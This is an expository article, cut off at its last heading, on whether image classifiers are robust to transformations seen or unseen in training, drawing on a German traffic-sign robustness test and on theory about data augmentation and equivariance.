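# Robustness of image classifiers to transformations seen and not seen in training

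## The claim, and a traffic-sign test that illustrates it

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one category from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "priority road", or a photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant". A classifier's robustness is the degree to which its answer stays correct when the image changes in a way that should not matter. A stop sign is still a stop sign at dusk or when the camera is slightly tilted. A transformation is a change that leaves the correct label the same, such as a small rotation, a shift, or a change in hue or brightness. Perturbation is a broader term for any change to the input, including noise, blur and pixel changes an attacker makes to cause a mistake.

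One common claim in research papers and engineering practice is that a classifier is robust to the transformations included in its training. If this is right, a classifier trained on images that include rotated signs will read rotated signs. Zhang (2021) makes a broad version of this claim, covering twenty-four physical transformations that include geometric, photometric and weather changes. Attacks using each transformation significantly reduced the accuracy of neural networks, and training on transformed images recovered a significant part of the loss.

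The other, broader claim is that better-chosen training images or a better network design also make a classifier robust to perturbations that training never included. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) is an early example of attributing robustness to design. It credits a spatial transformer layer with making a sign classifier more robust to translation, rotation and scaling. The layer computes a geometric correction for each image and applies it before the later layers run. The hope is that such architectures provide robustness without needing training examples of each transformation.

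The first claim sounds close to common sense, but it is vague about how robust the classifier is, over what range, and by what measure. The second would be much more useful if true, because nobody can list in advance every condition a camera will encounter on the road.

A small German study illustrates both claims with traffic signs. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's cyber-security agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists what sign recognition has to cope with: widely varying light, reflections, partly hidden signs, and dirt and damage on signs and sensors. In 2020, BSI investigated for the first time how far the reliability of AI systems can be tested under such conditions, using traffic signs as the example. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this joint work by BSI and the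 Zurich company LatticeFlow. The networks are old now and were modest even then, but the study is still a good place to learn the vocabulary, and both its results and its gaps are useful.

### What training does to a classifier

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns those numbers into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. To set the parameters, a training algorithm runs the function on labelled images, measures the error in the scores, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure specifies how to handle rotation or dim light. Tilting an image by ten degrees changes a large share of its numbers,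 and if every training photograph is upright, training does not push the function to treat the tilted and upright versions alike.

Some of that push can come from the architecture, meaning the layout of the function before training begins. A convolutional network slides small filters, each perhaps three by three weights, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers in the same way. Because the same filter is used everywhere, moving a sign five pixels to the right also moves the responses five pixels to the right. This is called equivariance, which means that the internal representation changes in a fixed, predictable way when the input is transformed. Invariance means that the output, or an internal representation, does not change at all. Convolution provides approximate equivariance to translation.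 It is not exact because images have edges and most networks skip positions to save computation. Convolution does not provide anything comparable for rotation or changes in size.

A vision transformer, the other architecture in wide use, has less built-in tolerance to shifts. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers tagged with its position, and mixes information between all the patches through an operation called attention. How it classifies a shifted sign depends mostly on its training data. Both networks in the German test were convolutional.

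The rest of a classifier's robustness has to come from examples, and the standard way to supply them is data augmentation. Each time the training algorithm uses an image, it first applies a random transformation and keeps the label, so one photograph of a stop sign yields thousands of slightly different images. The person who sets up the training chooses an interval of strengths to draw from, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees either way. This interval is called the training range. A seen transformation is one that appears in the augmentation or in the original training photographs, and an unseen one appears in neither. The photographs may already contain a good deal of rotation and brightness change before augmentation, because photographers do not hold cameras perfectly level and the sun moves.

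### Average case and worst case

Suppose someone wants a single number for how well a classifier $f$ withstands rotations of up to 15 degrees. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the test images, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for their correct labels and $T$ for the range of rotations. One option is to rotate each image at random and measure accuracy:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

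This is average-case robustness. The other option is to give an image credit only if the classifier gets it right at every rotation in the range:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is worst-case robustness. It can never exceed the average-case figure, and it can fall a long way below it. Take 100 signs and the 31 whole-degree angles from −15 to +15. Say the classifier reads 60 of the signs correctly at all angles and misreads each of the other 40 at exactly one angle. That makes 40 errors in 3,100 trials, so average-case robustness is 98.7%. Worst-case robustness is 60%. Either number could appear in a paper as "robustness to rotation", and neither would be wrong.

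Which of them matters depends on the use. A car's camera takes many frames of a sign as the car approaches, so one bad frame in thirty may do no harm if the software combines them. But an attacker who can choose the angle needs only one bad frame.

Berghoff and colleagues chose the worst case, with two adjustments that are common in practice. They counted only images that the network classifies correctly when unchanged, and they looked for failures by search, since nobody can try every angle in a continuous range. The result is what they call the robustness score. With $C$ for the correctly classified images and $S$ for the transformations that the search actually tries,

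$$R=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\min_{t\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

The paper's example is a score of 86.5% for rotations up to 15 degrees. This would mean that, for 13.5% of the signs read correctly before rotation, the search found a rotation that the network gets wrong.

The score is an optimistic estimate because an image counts as robust if the search happens to miss the angle that breaks it. Ruling out such misses requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that the network's answer on a given image holds for every transformation in the range. In 2021, the methods for producing these proofs did not yet scale to networks of practical size. The score also excludes images that the network misclassified before any transformation, which raises it further. Multiplying the score by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images classified correctly throughout the tested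 range, which is about 95.1% for a network with 97.4% accuracy and a rotation score of 97.6%.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), a framework for testing image and language classifiers, uses "robustness score" for a different quantity, the fraction of all test inputs that a model gets right under one fixed setting, such as medium blur with low brightness. It then averages these scores over many settings. Because this measures the average case, 95% is a much weaker result here than in the German search.

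### Two networks and nine scores

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains 39,209 colour photographs for training and 12,630 for testing, sorted into 43 kinds of sign. The photographs are small, some only 25 pixels across, and come from daytime driving in Germany, with about 30 of each physical sign.

Berghoff and colleagues trained two networks on the traffic-sign images. The "pre-trained" network uses Inception-v3, a convolutional design from 2016, and started with parameters already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and reached 99.0% accuracy on the signs. The "self-trained" network uses a smaller, related design and was trained from scratch. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and reached 97.4%.

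Both networks trained under the same augmentation policy:

- a random crop with sides between 0.6 and 1.0 of the original length;
- a rotation of between −15 and +15 degrees;
- changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1;
- conversion to grey-scale with a probability of 0.1.

After these steps, the image is resized to the network's input size. Cropping to a window with sides 0.6 of the original and stretching it back to full size therefore enlarges the sign by up to two thirds, and an off-centre window also moves it. No step in the policy makes the sign smaller.

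The test's geometric family of perturbations consisted of rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, blurring, sharpening and flipping (only for signs that keep their meaning when flipped). The colour family consisted of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, grey-scale and colour depth. The test also used three types of random noise (Gaussian, uniform and impulse). Researchers also class noise and blur as common corruptions, which are standard sets of synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital damage, usually in graded severities.

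The test also included pixel perturbations, in which each pixel may change independently within a budget. An $L_0$ budget limits how many pixels change but lets each of them change by any amount. An $L_\infty$ budget lets every pixel change but caps the size of each change. Two further perturbations were designed for road conditions. One inserts a single sticker on the sign, at varying position, size and angle. The other, "adaptive brightness", lightens some parts of the image and darkens others, as patchy light and reflective surfaces do. The ordinary brightness test changes the whole image by the same amount.

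The table gives the scores that Berghoff and colleagues print for both networks, beside what the augmentation policy contained.

| Perturbation | Self-trained | Pre-trained | In the augmentation policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% | yes |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Brightness, whole image | 93.9% | 96.6% | yes |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% | enlargement only |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% | no |
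| Pixel changes, $L_0$ | 61.3% | 96.8% | no |
| Pixel changes, $L_\infty$ | 53.5% | 2.1% | no |
| Brightness, varying within the image | 37.4% | 56.1% | no |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% | no |

At first sight, these results fit the first claim. The three transformations that the policy fully covers all score at least 93.9% on both networks, which is high for worst-case scores. Scaling, which the policy covers in one direction, scores lower on the small network. Most transformations outside the policy score badly. On the better network, the score falls from 96.6% for whole-image brightness to 56.1% for adaptive brightness, although a person might describe both changes in the same words.

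Gaussian noise is an exception to the pattern. It is not in the policy, yet both networks scored higher on it than on whole-image brightness. The pre-trained network also scored higher on $L_0$ pixel changes than on whole-image brightness, but only by a fraction of a point. Camera grain in the photographs may have exposed the networks to noise during training, the tested noise may have been mild, or the networks may have learned some general tolerance that does not depend on any particular example. The last of these would be a small piece of evidence for the second claim, but the scores are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

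The pre-trained network scores 98.8% on the Gaussian noise test but only 2.1% on the $L_\infty$ test, even though both tests can change every pixel by a modest amount. Much of the gap must come from how the changes are chosen. Gaussian noise is random, while an $L_\infty$ search looks for the particular pattern of small changes that makes the network fail. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not have allowed changes of equal size, but it clearly illustrates the difference between average-case and worst-case performance in a single network.

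### Two transformations at once

Real photographs seldom vary in only one way at a time. A sign seen from further away is smaller, probably off-centre and perhaps in shadow. Berghoff and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of transformations, and in most cases the score was lower for the pair than for either transformation alone. The score was 94.7% for translation alone, 93.0% for scaling alone and 85.5% for the two together.

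Some drop is bound to happen when the search can use both translation and scaling. A sign that fails under translation alone will normally fail the combined test too, since the search can leave the scale unchanged. At most 5.3% of signs fail the translation test and at most 7.0% fail the scaling test, so at most 12.3% fail at least one and at least 87.7% pass both. Only 85.5% pass the combined test, so at least 2.2% of signs pass each test alone but fail some combination of translation and scaling.

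The calculation assumes that the three figures come from one network and one set of ranges, and the 2.2% is meaningless if they come from different networks. The assumption may not hold, because the 93.0% for scaling matches neither network's scaling score in the table. It equals their average to the nearest tenth, but averaging can't explain the other printed pair, whose rotation figure of 96.1% is below both networks' rotation scores. The tests of pairs may have used other ranges.

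That other pair shows that a drop in accuracy proves little by itself. Accuracy was 96.1% with rotation, 96.9% with blur and 93.5% with both together. Since 3.9% of signs fail the rotation test and 3.1% fail the blur test, at least 93.0% pass both, which is less than the 93.5% that pass the combined test. From these three scores, we can't tell whether the whole decline comes from signs that had failed one of the single tests or whether it includes some, up to 2.6%, that fail only the combination.

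Arif and colleagues address the same problem by reducing the number of tests. The number of combinations grows quickly, and three perturbations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, already require 216 tests. One does not know beforehand whether the perturbations act independently. If they did, one could multiply the accuracies under each perturbation instead of running the combined test. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate perturbations would imply 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, under all three together. Their framework runs the tests with one or two perturbations, trains a second model on the results and uses it to predict the rest. Across five image and language tasks, its error in estimating average robustness stayed below 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier.

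The multiplication rule gives 88.1% for translation and scaling on the German signs, somewhat above the 85.5% that the search found, and 93.1% for rotation and blur, slightly below the actual 93.5%. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the rule applies to fixed settings, and a worst-case search over a pair covers far more settings than two separate searches do. Ten shifts and ten sizes make 20 single tests but 100 combinations, and one misclassified combination is enough to count the sign as a failure.

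It is doubtful that the translation and scaling result shows a failure on an unseen combination, because the augmentation policy used random crops, which both shift and enlarge the image. Training therefore contained plenty of signs that were both off-centre and too large, but none that the policy had made off-centre and too small. The published scores don't show whether the failures are among the small, off-centre signs, but a plot of failures against shift and scale would. The authors recommend plots of this kind over single scores.

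### What the test cannot show

The first claim is that training on a transformation causes robustness to it. Testing this would require training two networks that differ only in whether the augmentation included, say, rotation, and then running the same search on both. Berghoff and colleagues wanted to work out how to test a finished classifier, and they trained both of their networks with the same augmentation policy, so there is no network trained without rotation for comparison. The 97.6% might be due entirely to the augmentation. It might also be due in good part to slightly tilted signs in the photographs, or be high because a sign turned by a few degrees is not very hard to read. The paper says that brittleness correlates "at least partly" with how well the training data or the augmentation represented each perturbation, and it assumes, but does not show, that training gives the networks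 a certain baseline robustness of this kind.

The seen and unseen perturbations also differ in how many parameters can be varied. Rotation, hue and whole-image brightness each have one. A sticker has several (its position, size and angle), adaptive brightness has many, and an $L_\infty$ perturbation has one for every colour value of every pixel, which makes 3,072 for inputs to the small network and 268,203 for inputs to the large one. A search over more parameters has more chances to find a failure. Some of the contrast in the table between seen and unseen perturbations therefore probably comes from the size of the search space. Gaussian noise, whose individual values are random rather than searched, would fit that explanation rather well. The test doesn't show how much of the contrast this accounts for.

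The comparison doesn't establish the second claim either, because the two networks differ in size, pre-training and input resolution all at once. The network with the larger architecture and richer training data does score higher on seven of the nine perturbations, and its failure rate on rotation is about a fifth of the other's (0.5% against 2.4%). But this advantage could come from any of the three differences or some mixture of them. Resolution alone could matter a lot. The large network's input has 87 times as many pixels, which would make changing a handful of them matter less and would give an $L_\infty$ search far more pixels to alter. The networks differ most on these two kinds of perturbation. The authors say they took resolution into account in the testing, but they still attribute part of the variation to it.

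The two exceptions were stickers, where the network with more data and higher accuracy did worse than the small one (27.2% against 33.8%), and $L_\infty$ changes, where it failed almost completely. Pre-training, size and resolution therefore did not produce robustness here that carries over to every new perturbation.

The results for these two networks may understate or overstate the robustness of other systems. Berghoff and colleagues had very limited resources for training and expect car makers' systems to be more robust on average. They also expect that specialised attacks would lower their own networks' scores further, because the tests concentrated on random, naturally occurring changes. They still call it "audacious" to use networks this brittle where safety depends on them. They examined the small network's failures on "priority road" signs and found recognisable conditions, such as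 direct sunlight, very low brightness and objects in front of the sign. Such findings are more useful to an engineer than a percentage because they suggest which photographs to collect next. In 2022, BSI went on to develop general requirements and tools for auditing AI systems in vehicles.

### Five senses of "unseen"

Much of the disagreement about the second claim comes from the word "unseen", which people use for at least five situations. A classifier can do well in one and badly in another.

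1. The transformation is familiar but stronger than in training. With a training range of 15 degrees, a sign tilted by 25 degrees is unseen in this sense. A robustness score therefore means little without the range behind it. For the German test the exact bounds are in a separate technical report that Bielik, Tsankov, Krause and Vechev wrote for BSI in 2020, *Reliability Assessment of Traffic Sign Classifiers*.

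2. Each transformation is familiar but the combination is new. Augmentation usually applies several transformations to the same image, so a combination is often less new than it looks, as the random crop shows. One has to read the policy to know.

3. The transformation is familiar but not for this category of object. Suppose training included rotated speed-limit signs, while every stop sign stood upright. A classifier that had learned something about rotation in general would cope with a tilted stop sign; one that had only learned what tilted speed-limit signs look like might not. The German test has no bearing on this, since its policy applied to all 43 kinds of sign.

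4. The transformation is familiar but something else produces it. Software that rotates an image has to invent pixel values between the old ones and fill in the empty corners. A tilted camera does neither. In the same way, a program darkens an image by changing every pixel according to one rule, and evening does not.

5. The perturbation is of a different kind altogether, such as a sticker for a network whose augmentation consisted of crops, rotations and colour changes.

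The boundaries between these senses are not sharp. Adaptive brightness could fit the fourth sense, as a more faithful way of producing a change in lighting, or the fifth, as a new perturbation that only shares a name with an old one. Results can also differ widely within one sense. The pre-trained network scored 98.8% on Gaussian noise and 27.2% on stickers, although both were new kinds of perturbation for it if the photographs contained no appreciable noise of their own.

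## What theory says about learning a transformation from examples

The German test could not show whether augmentation caused the high scores on hue, rotation and brightness. Theorists instead fix a training procedure and a kind of transformation, and prove what follows from them. Their theorems are precise, but most concern transformations that are mathematically much simpler than those in an augmentation policy.

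### Three losses

Counting mistakes gives a training algorithm little to work with, because a tiny adjustment of the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. The algorithm instead minimises a loss, a number that falls gradually as the classifier's scores improve. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the classifier with those parameters, and $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ for the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. A usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct category, so that a probability of 99% costs 0.01 and a probability of 5% costs 3.0. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $n$ training images:

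$$L_{\text{ord}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Augmentation replaces the loss on each image by its average over transformations $t$ drawn at random from the training range $T$:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),y_i\big)\big].$$

In practice, nobody computes that average in full, and Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that nobody needs to. If the algorithm applies one random transformation to each image and updates the parameters using the result, the update is on average the same as one computed from the full $L_{\text{aug}}$. Standard data augmentation is therefore already a way of minimising the average loss.

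The worst-case loss takes a maximum where augmentation takes an average:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\in T}\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

Minimising it requires a search for the most damaging transformation of every image at every step, and ordinary augmentation does no such search.

The average loss can be low even when the loss at one angle is high. If the loss on one sign is 0.01 at thirty of the 31 whole-degree angles from −15 to +15 and 3.0 at the other, the average is only 0.11, yet the classifier misreads the sign at one angle. A much lower average would rule this out. A classifier must be right if it gives the correct category more than half the probability, which corresponds to any loss below 0.69. If the average over the 31 angles is below 0.022, the loss cannot reach 0.69 at any of them. Augmentation can therefore produce worst-case robustness,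 at least on training images and over a short list of angles, if training drives the loss low enough. The argument fails over a continuous range, because a very narrow band of angles with high loss adds almost nothing to the average.

### Groups, orbits and the four quarter-turns

Most of the theory assumes that the transformations form a group. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the transformation that changes nothing, applying one member after another always gives a member, and every member can be undone by a member. The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group can turn it into.

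The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, because any two of them combine to give another rotation in the set and each can be undone by one in the set. For example, turning an image by 270 degrees and then by 180 is the same as turning it by 90, and a 270-degree turn undoes a 90-degree turn. These rotations are exact on a square image, since each pixel lands on a pixel position. The orbit of a photograph of a stop sign consists of four images, one for each rotation.

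Suppose a classifier has two categories, "stop" and "other", and let $f(x)$ be the probability it gives to "stop". Write $r$ for a quarter-turn and average the output over the orbit:

$$\bar f(x)=\tfrac14\big[f(x)+f(rx)+f(r^2x)+f(r^3x)\big].$$

If the image is first rotated by a quarter-turn, each term in the sum moves along by one place, and the last becomes $f(r^4x)$. Four quarter-turns restore the image, so $f(r^4x)=f(x)$. The sum therefore contains the same four numbers, and $\bar f(rx)=\bar f(x)$ exactly, for any $f$. With exact invariance, average-case and worst-case robustness over the group both equal ordinary accuracy.

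Invariant answers can still be wrong. Suppose the original classifier gives a stop sign scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 in its four positions. It is right in two of them, while the averaged classifier gives 0.55 and is right in all four. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the original is right only when the sign is upright, and the averaged classifier gives 0.4 and is wrong in all four positions.

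### What averaging gains

Chen and colleagues analyse augmentation as averaging over orbits. Their main assumption is that the data have no preferred orientation: a rotated image, with its label, must be just as likely to occur as the original. Let $X$ be a random image, $g$ a random member of the group, and $f$ any quantity that one computes from an image, such as a score or a loss. Then

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\big].$$

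The last term is the average variance within an orbit, and averaging reduces the variance by exactly this amount. For the first stop sign above, the term is 0.0525. When $f$ is the loss or its gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters), less variance means the trained classifier depends less on which photographs were in the training set, so it should be more accurate on new ones.

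This result is about accuracy and doesn't guarantee invariance. Augmentation averages the loss over an orbit, whereas the quarter-turn construction averages the classifier's outputs, which guarantees that the classifier is invariant.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate what averaging the outputs is worth. They keep the assumption about orientation and add that the correct answer $Y$ does not change under the group, apart from independent random noise. The gain in squared error is then

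$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\bar f(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\bar f(X))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side measures how far $f$ is from being invariant, so squared error falls for any classifier that is not already invariant. The correct answer for the first stop sign is 1 in every position, and its mean squared error falls from 0.255 to 0.2025. The difference, 0.0525, is again the variance within the orbit. The theorem does not guarantee more correct answers, however. For the second sign, the squared error also falls, from 0.445 to 0.36, but the number of correct readings drops from one to none.

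For linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, Elesedy and Zaidi get the gain in closed form. With $d$ inputs, $n$ training examples, $n>d+1$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of free weights that the symmetry eliminates. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 weights. Invariance to quarter-turns forces them to be equal in sets of four, which leaves 256 free and makes $\dim A$ equal to 768. With 2,049 training images the gain is $0.75\sigma^2$, and with 11,265 it is a tenth of that. A built-in symmetry matters most when data are scarce. The formula assumes inputs from a normal distribution with unrelated pixels, and photographs look nothing like that, so it is the shape of the result that carries over, if anything does.

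The comparison is between a fitted model and its own averaged version, both without augmentation, so it doesn't show whether augmentation could do as well. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tracks how the number of training examples a network needs changes with the size of the group. It concludes that the advantage of a built-in symmetry over augmentation depends on the two methods using unequal amounts of computation at test time. Elesedy and Zaidi's formula is consistent with this, since averaging a trained model's outputs at test time lowers its squared error whatever the model has learned, provided the task has the symmetry.

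### Large ensembles, and single networks

An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random parameters and train separately, and whose outputs are averaged. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that an ensemble can acquire a symmetry from augmentation alone, without averaging over rotated inputs. They assume infinitely wide layers, an infinite ensemble, a squared-error loss, a finite group, and a training set that contains every transformed copy of every image.

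The proof relies on the fact that, in the infinite-width limit, the ensemble's average output is given by a simpler method called kernel regression. This method predicts the score of a new image from the labels of the training images and a fixed measure of similarity between images, the neural tangent kernel. For a plain network without convolutions, rotating two images together leaves their similarity unchanged. So if a new image is rotated by 90 degrees, its similarity to any training image equals the similarity of the unrotated image to that training image rotated back. The training set also contains this rotated-back copy, with the same label. Rotating the new image is therefore equivalent to reordering the training set, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

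This holds at every moment of training and for every input, including images unlike the training images. However, the theorem applies only to the average, and the individual networks need not be invariant at all.

Gerken and Kessel tested how much of the theoretical result holds at realistic sizes. They trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, with each image in 16 orientations. They then showed the networks handwritten digits and counted how many of a digit's 16 orientations received the same answer as the unrotated digit. The count was 12.8 for single networks with augmentation and 15.2 for an ensemble of 100. Digits have no correct answer among the clothing categories, so the test measures only invariance.

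*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the most artificial assumptions. Its theorem covers finite-width networks trained on randomly transformed images, as long as the random starting parameters have no preferred orientation and the architecture satisfies a symmetry condition. The paper says this symmetry condition often holds, but leaves open how large the error is for a small ensemble, such as ten networks. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) derives a continuous-time version of the result and describes its guarantee for ensembles as weak.

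Most classifiers in use are single networks, and the recent theorems about these are weaker. According to *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026), a network that is equivariant when training starts stays equivariant under full augmentation. For other starting points and a broad class of losses, the paper proves that a finite symmetry of the data generally creates no new conserved quantity, meaning a combination of parameters that must stay constant during training. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that, among equivariant parameter settings, augmented training can come to rest at the same points as training a network restricted to those settings.

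*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends the preservation result to networks that learn a probability distribution over their parameters. It also shows that if the loss has a unique minimum, that minimum is symmetric. Ordinary networks start from random parameters, which almost never have the symmetry, and their losses have many minima, so none of these theorems guarantees that augmentation will make them invariant.

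### From some categories to others

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) suggests that a network trained on speed-limit signs at every angle, but on stop signs only upright, would generally struggle to read a tilted stop sign. Perin and Deny rotated handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and trained a plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on everything except the upright images of one digit. All three did well on new images of the combinations of digit and angle they had trained on, but considerably worse on the missing combination. Adding more angles helped, but training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not.

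Their explanation uses the same kernel regression. Consider two images, one from each category, and all their rotated copies, arranged in a circle so that the categories alternate. Label one category +1 and the other −1, and leave out one copy. If similarity depends only on distance around the circle, the error on the missing copy is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

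The table of similarities decomposes into waves, and the $\lambda$s are their strengths. The fastest wave, which alternates +, −, +, − as the labels do, has strength $\lambda_N$. The angle brackets denote an average over all waves. The predicted score is the correct label times $1-\varepsilon$, so the model misclassifies the missing copy when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.

In the smallest case, training includes sign B both upright and upside down, but sign A only upside down. Each image has similarity 1 to itself, $b$ to its own upside-down version, and $a$ to either version of the other sign. The four strengths are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ twice, and $\lambda_N=1-2a+b$. If $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, the error is 2.51 and the upright sign A, whose correct score is +1, gets −1.51. If $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, the error is 0.67 and the score is +0.33, which is correct. The model learns nothing about turning signs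 over from the two versions of sign B, and it succeeds only when sign A resembles its own upside-down version more than it resembles sign B, by a clear margin. With $a=0.2$, $b$ has to exceed about 0.285.

According to Perin and Deny, the network therefore succeeds only when the categories are far apart and the angles in training are close together. When the angles are close together, the network fills the gap between neighbouring angles rather than using what it learned about rotation from other digits.

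The theory's weak point is its assumption that the similarity measure stays fixed throughout training. It therefore can't describe a network that gradually builds a representation in which rotation works the same way for every category. Perin and Deny acknowledge that the measure does change in real networks, especially early in training, but they found that ordinary networks of finite width failed in much the same way. However, the formula did not fit convolutional networks that average over all positions in their last layer, as Inception-v3 does. The experiments trained networks from scratch on small images of digits, so they don't show what a network might carry over from a very large and varied training set.

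### Flat minima and perturbations of other kinds

The theorems so far concern transformations that appear in training for at least some images. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, try to explain why augmentation might also help against other kinds of perturbations. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters leave the loss low, and sharp if they raise it quickly.

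Their argument starts from an exchange between inputs and parameters. If an image changes by a small amount $\delta$, some small change $\Delta$ to the parameters would have had the same effect on the output:

$$f(x+\delta;\theta)=f(x;\theta+\Delta).$$

A classifier with low loss on all images near $x$ should therefore also have low loss for all parameters near $\theta$. Yoo and Yoon assume that the augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original. From this they derive that the least flat perfect solution on augmented data is at least as flat as the least flat one on the original data. Earlier work had linked flat minima to smaller errors on shifted data, and they use that link to bound the error on new kinds of image.

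The assumption about the ball does not suit transformations. Rotation has one parameter, so rotating one photograph produces a curve of images. The whole German augmentation policy has about nine parameters, so it produces a surface of about nine dimensions. The small network's images have 3,072 numbers each, and such a surface cannot contain a 3,072-dimensional ball. Gaussian noise fills a ball because it changes every number independently. Yoo and Yoon test their assumption by counting how many augmented images lie close to the original, but that is a weaker property, since a curve through the original also contains images arbitrarily close to it without containing a ball.

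The bound is true but useless for large changes. It adds up the training error on augmented images, a term for the difference between old and new images, and a term that shrinks as the ball grows. The middle term is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that an old image falls in the set and the probability that a new one does. For sharp and heavily blurred photographs, some set contains nearly all of one kind and nearly none of the other, so the term is close to 1. The bound then barely limits the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Support for Yoo and Yoon's account therefore has to come mostly from their benchmark results, which broadly fit it.

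### Where practice departs from the assumptions

Photographs have a preferred orientation, and it often carries information. On German roads, an arrow pointing down and to the right means "keep right", and a quarter-turn clockwise makes it "keep left". *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that an equivariant network learns the same thing from the original images as from fully rotated copies, so it can't use the fact that most signs are upright. Chen and colleagues find that when data are only roughly symmetric, averaging over transformed copies still lowers the variance but introduces a systematic error that depends on how much the transformed data differ from the original, so augmentation may do harm.

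Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, reach a similar conclusion by bounding the gap between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones. Their bound depends on the "group diameter", the furthest that any of the transformations can move an image. Augmentation with a small diameter does little to stop the network from memorising its training images, while a large diameter makes the training data less like the images the network will be used on. Moderate augmentation should therefore give the best accuracy on ordinary images, though robustness to strong rotations may require a wider range.

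Restricting the range of rotations avoids the problem with arrows, but the rotations no longer form a group. Two rotations of 10 degrees make 20, which is outside a range of 15 degrees either way. If a classifier's outputs are averaged over that range, the average for an upright sign covers angles from −15 to +15, and the average for a sign already tilted by 10 degrees covers −5 to +25. The two averages share only two thirds of their angles, so with scores between 0 and 1 they can differ by as much as a third. Gerken and Kessel's proof also fails without a group, because some of the turned-back copies it relies on are no longer in the training set. They note that their error bound for continuous groups holds at best on average when the augmentation draws from only a subset of the group.

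Rotating a digital image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees also loses information, because interpolating between the old pixel values blurs the image slightly. A 15-degree rotation pushes about a tenth of a square image out of the frame. Rotating it back restores neither the sharpness nor the corners. This affects even networks with built-in rotation symmetry. The one that Gerken and Kessel tested gave the same answer at all four quarter-turns, but at only 15.1 of 16 orientations on average.

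Changes of brightness have a similar defect. Pixel values usually stop at 255, so doubling the brightness sends both 130 and 200 to 255, and halving it afterwards can't recover the original values. Without that ceiling, multiplications by positive numbers would form a group, but an unbounded one, from which there is no way to draw uniformly. Elesedy and Zaidi assume a uniform draw. Chen and colleagues do so for convenience, but note that most of their results hold for other distributions.

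Finally, the sum in $L_{\text{aug}}$ covers only training images. A large enough network could bring it to zero by memorising every training photograph at every angle, yet its predictions on a new photograph could still change when the photograph is rotated. Perin and Deny cite Moskalev and colleagues for the same warning, that a network trained on augmented data may not be equivariant on images unlike its training images.

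## Experiments that add a transformation to training and then test it

The German traffic-sign study had no network trained without augmentation for comparison, and the theorems guarantee little about a single ordinary network. Other experiments compare the same network trained with and without a transformation. Most concern rotation and translation, which are easy to generate and have few enough parameters to search thoroughly.

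### Rotation and translation

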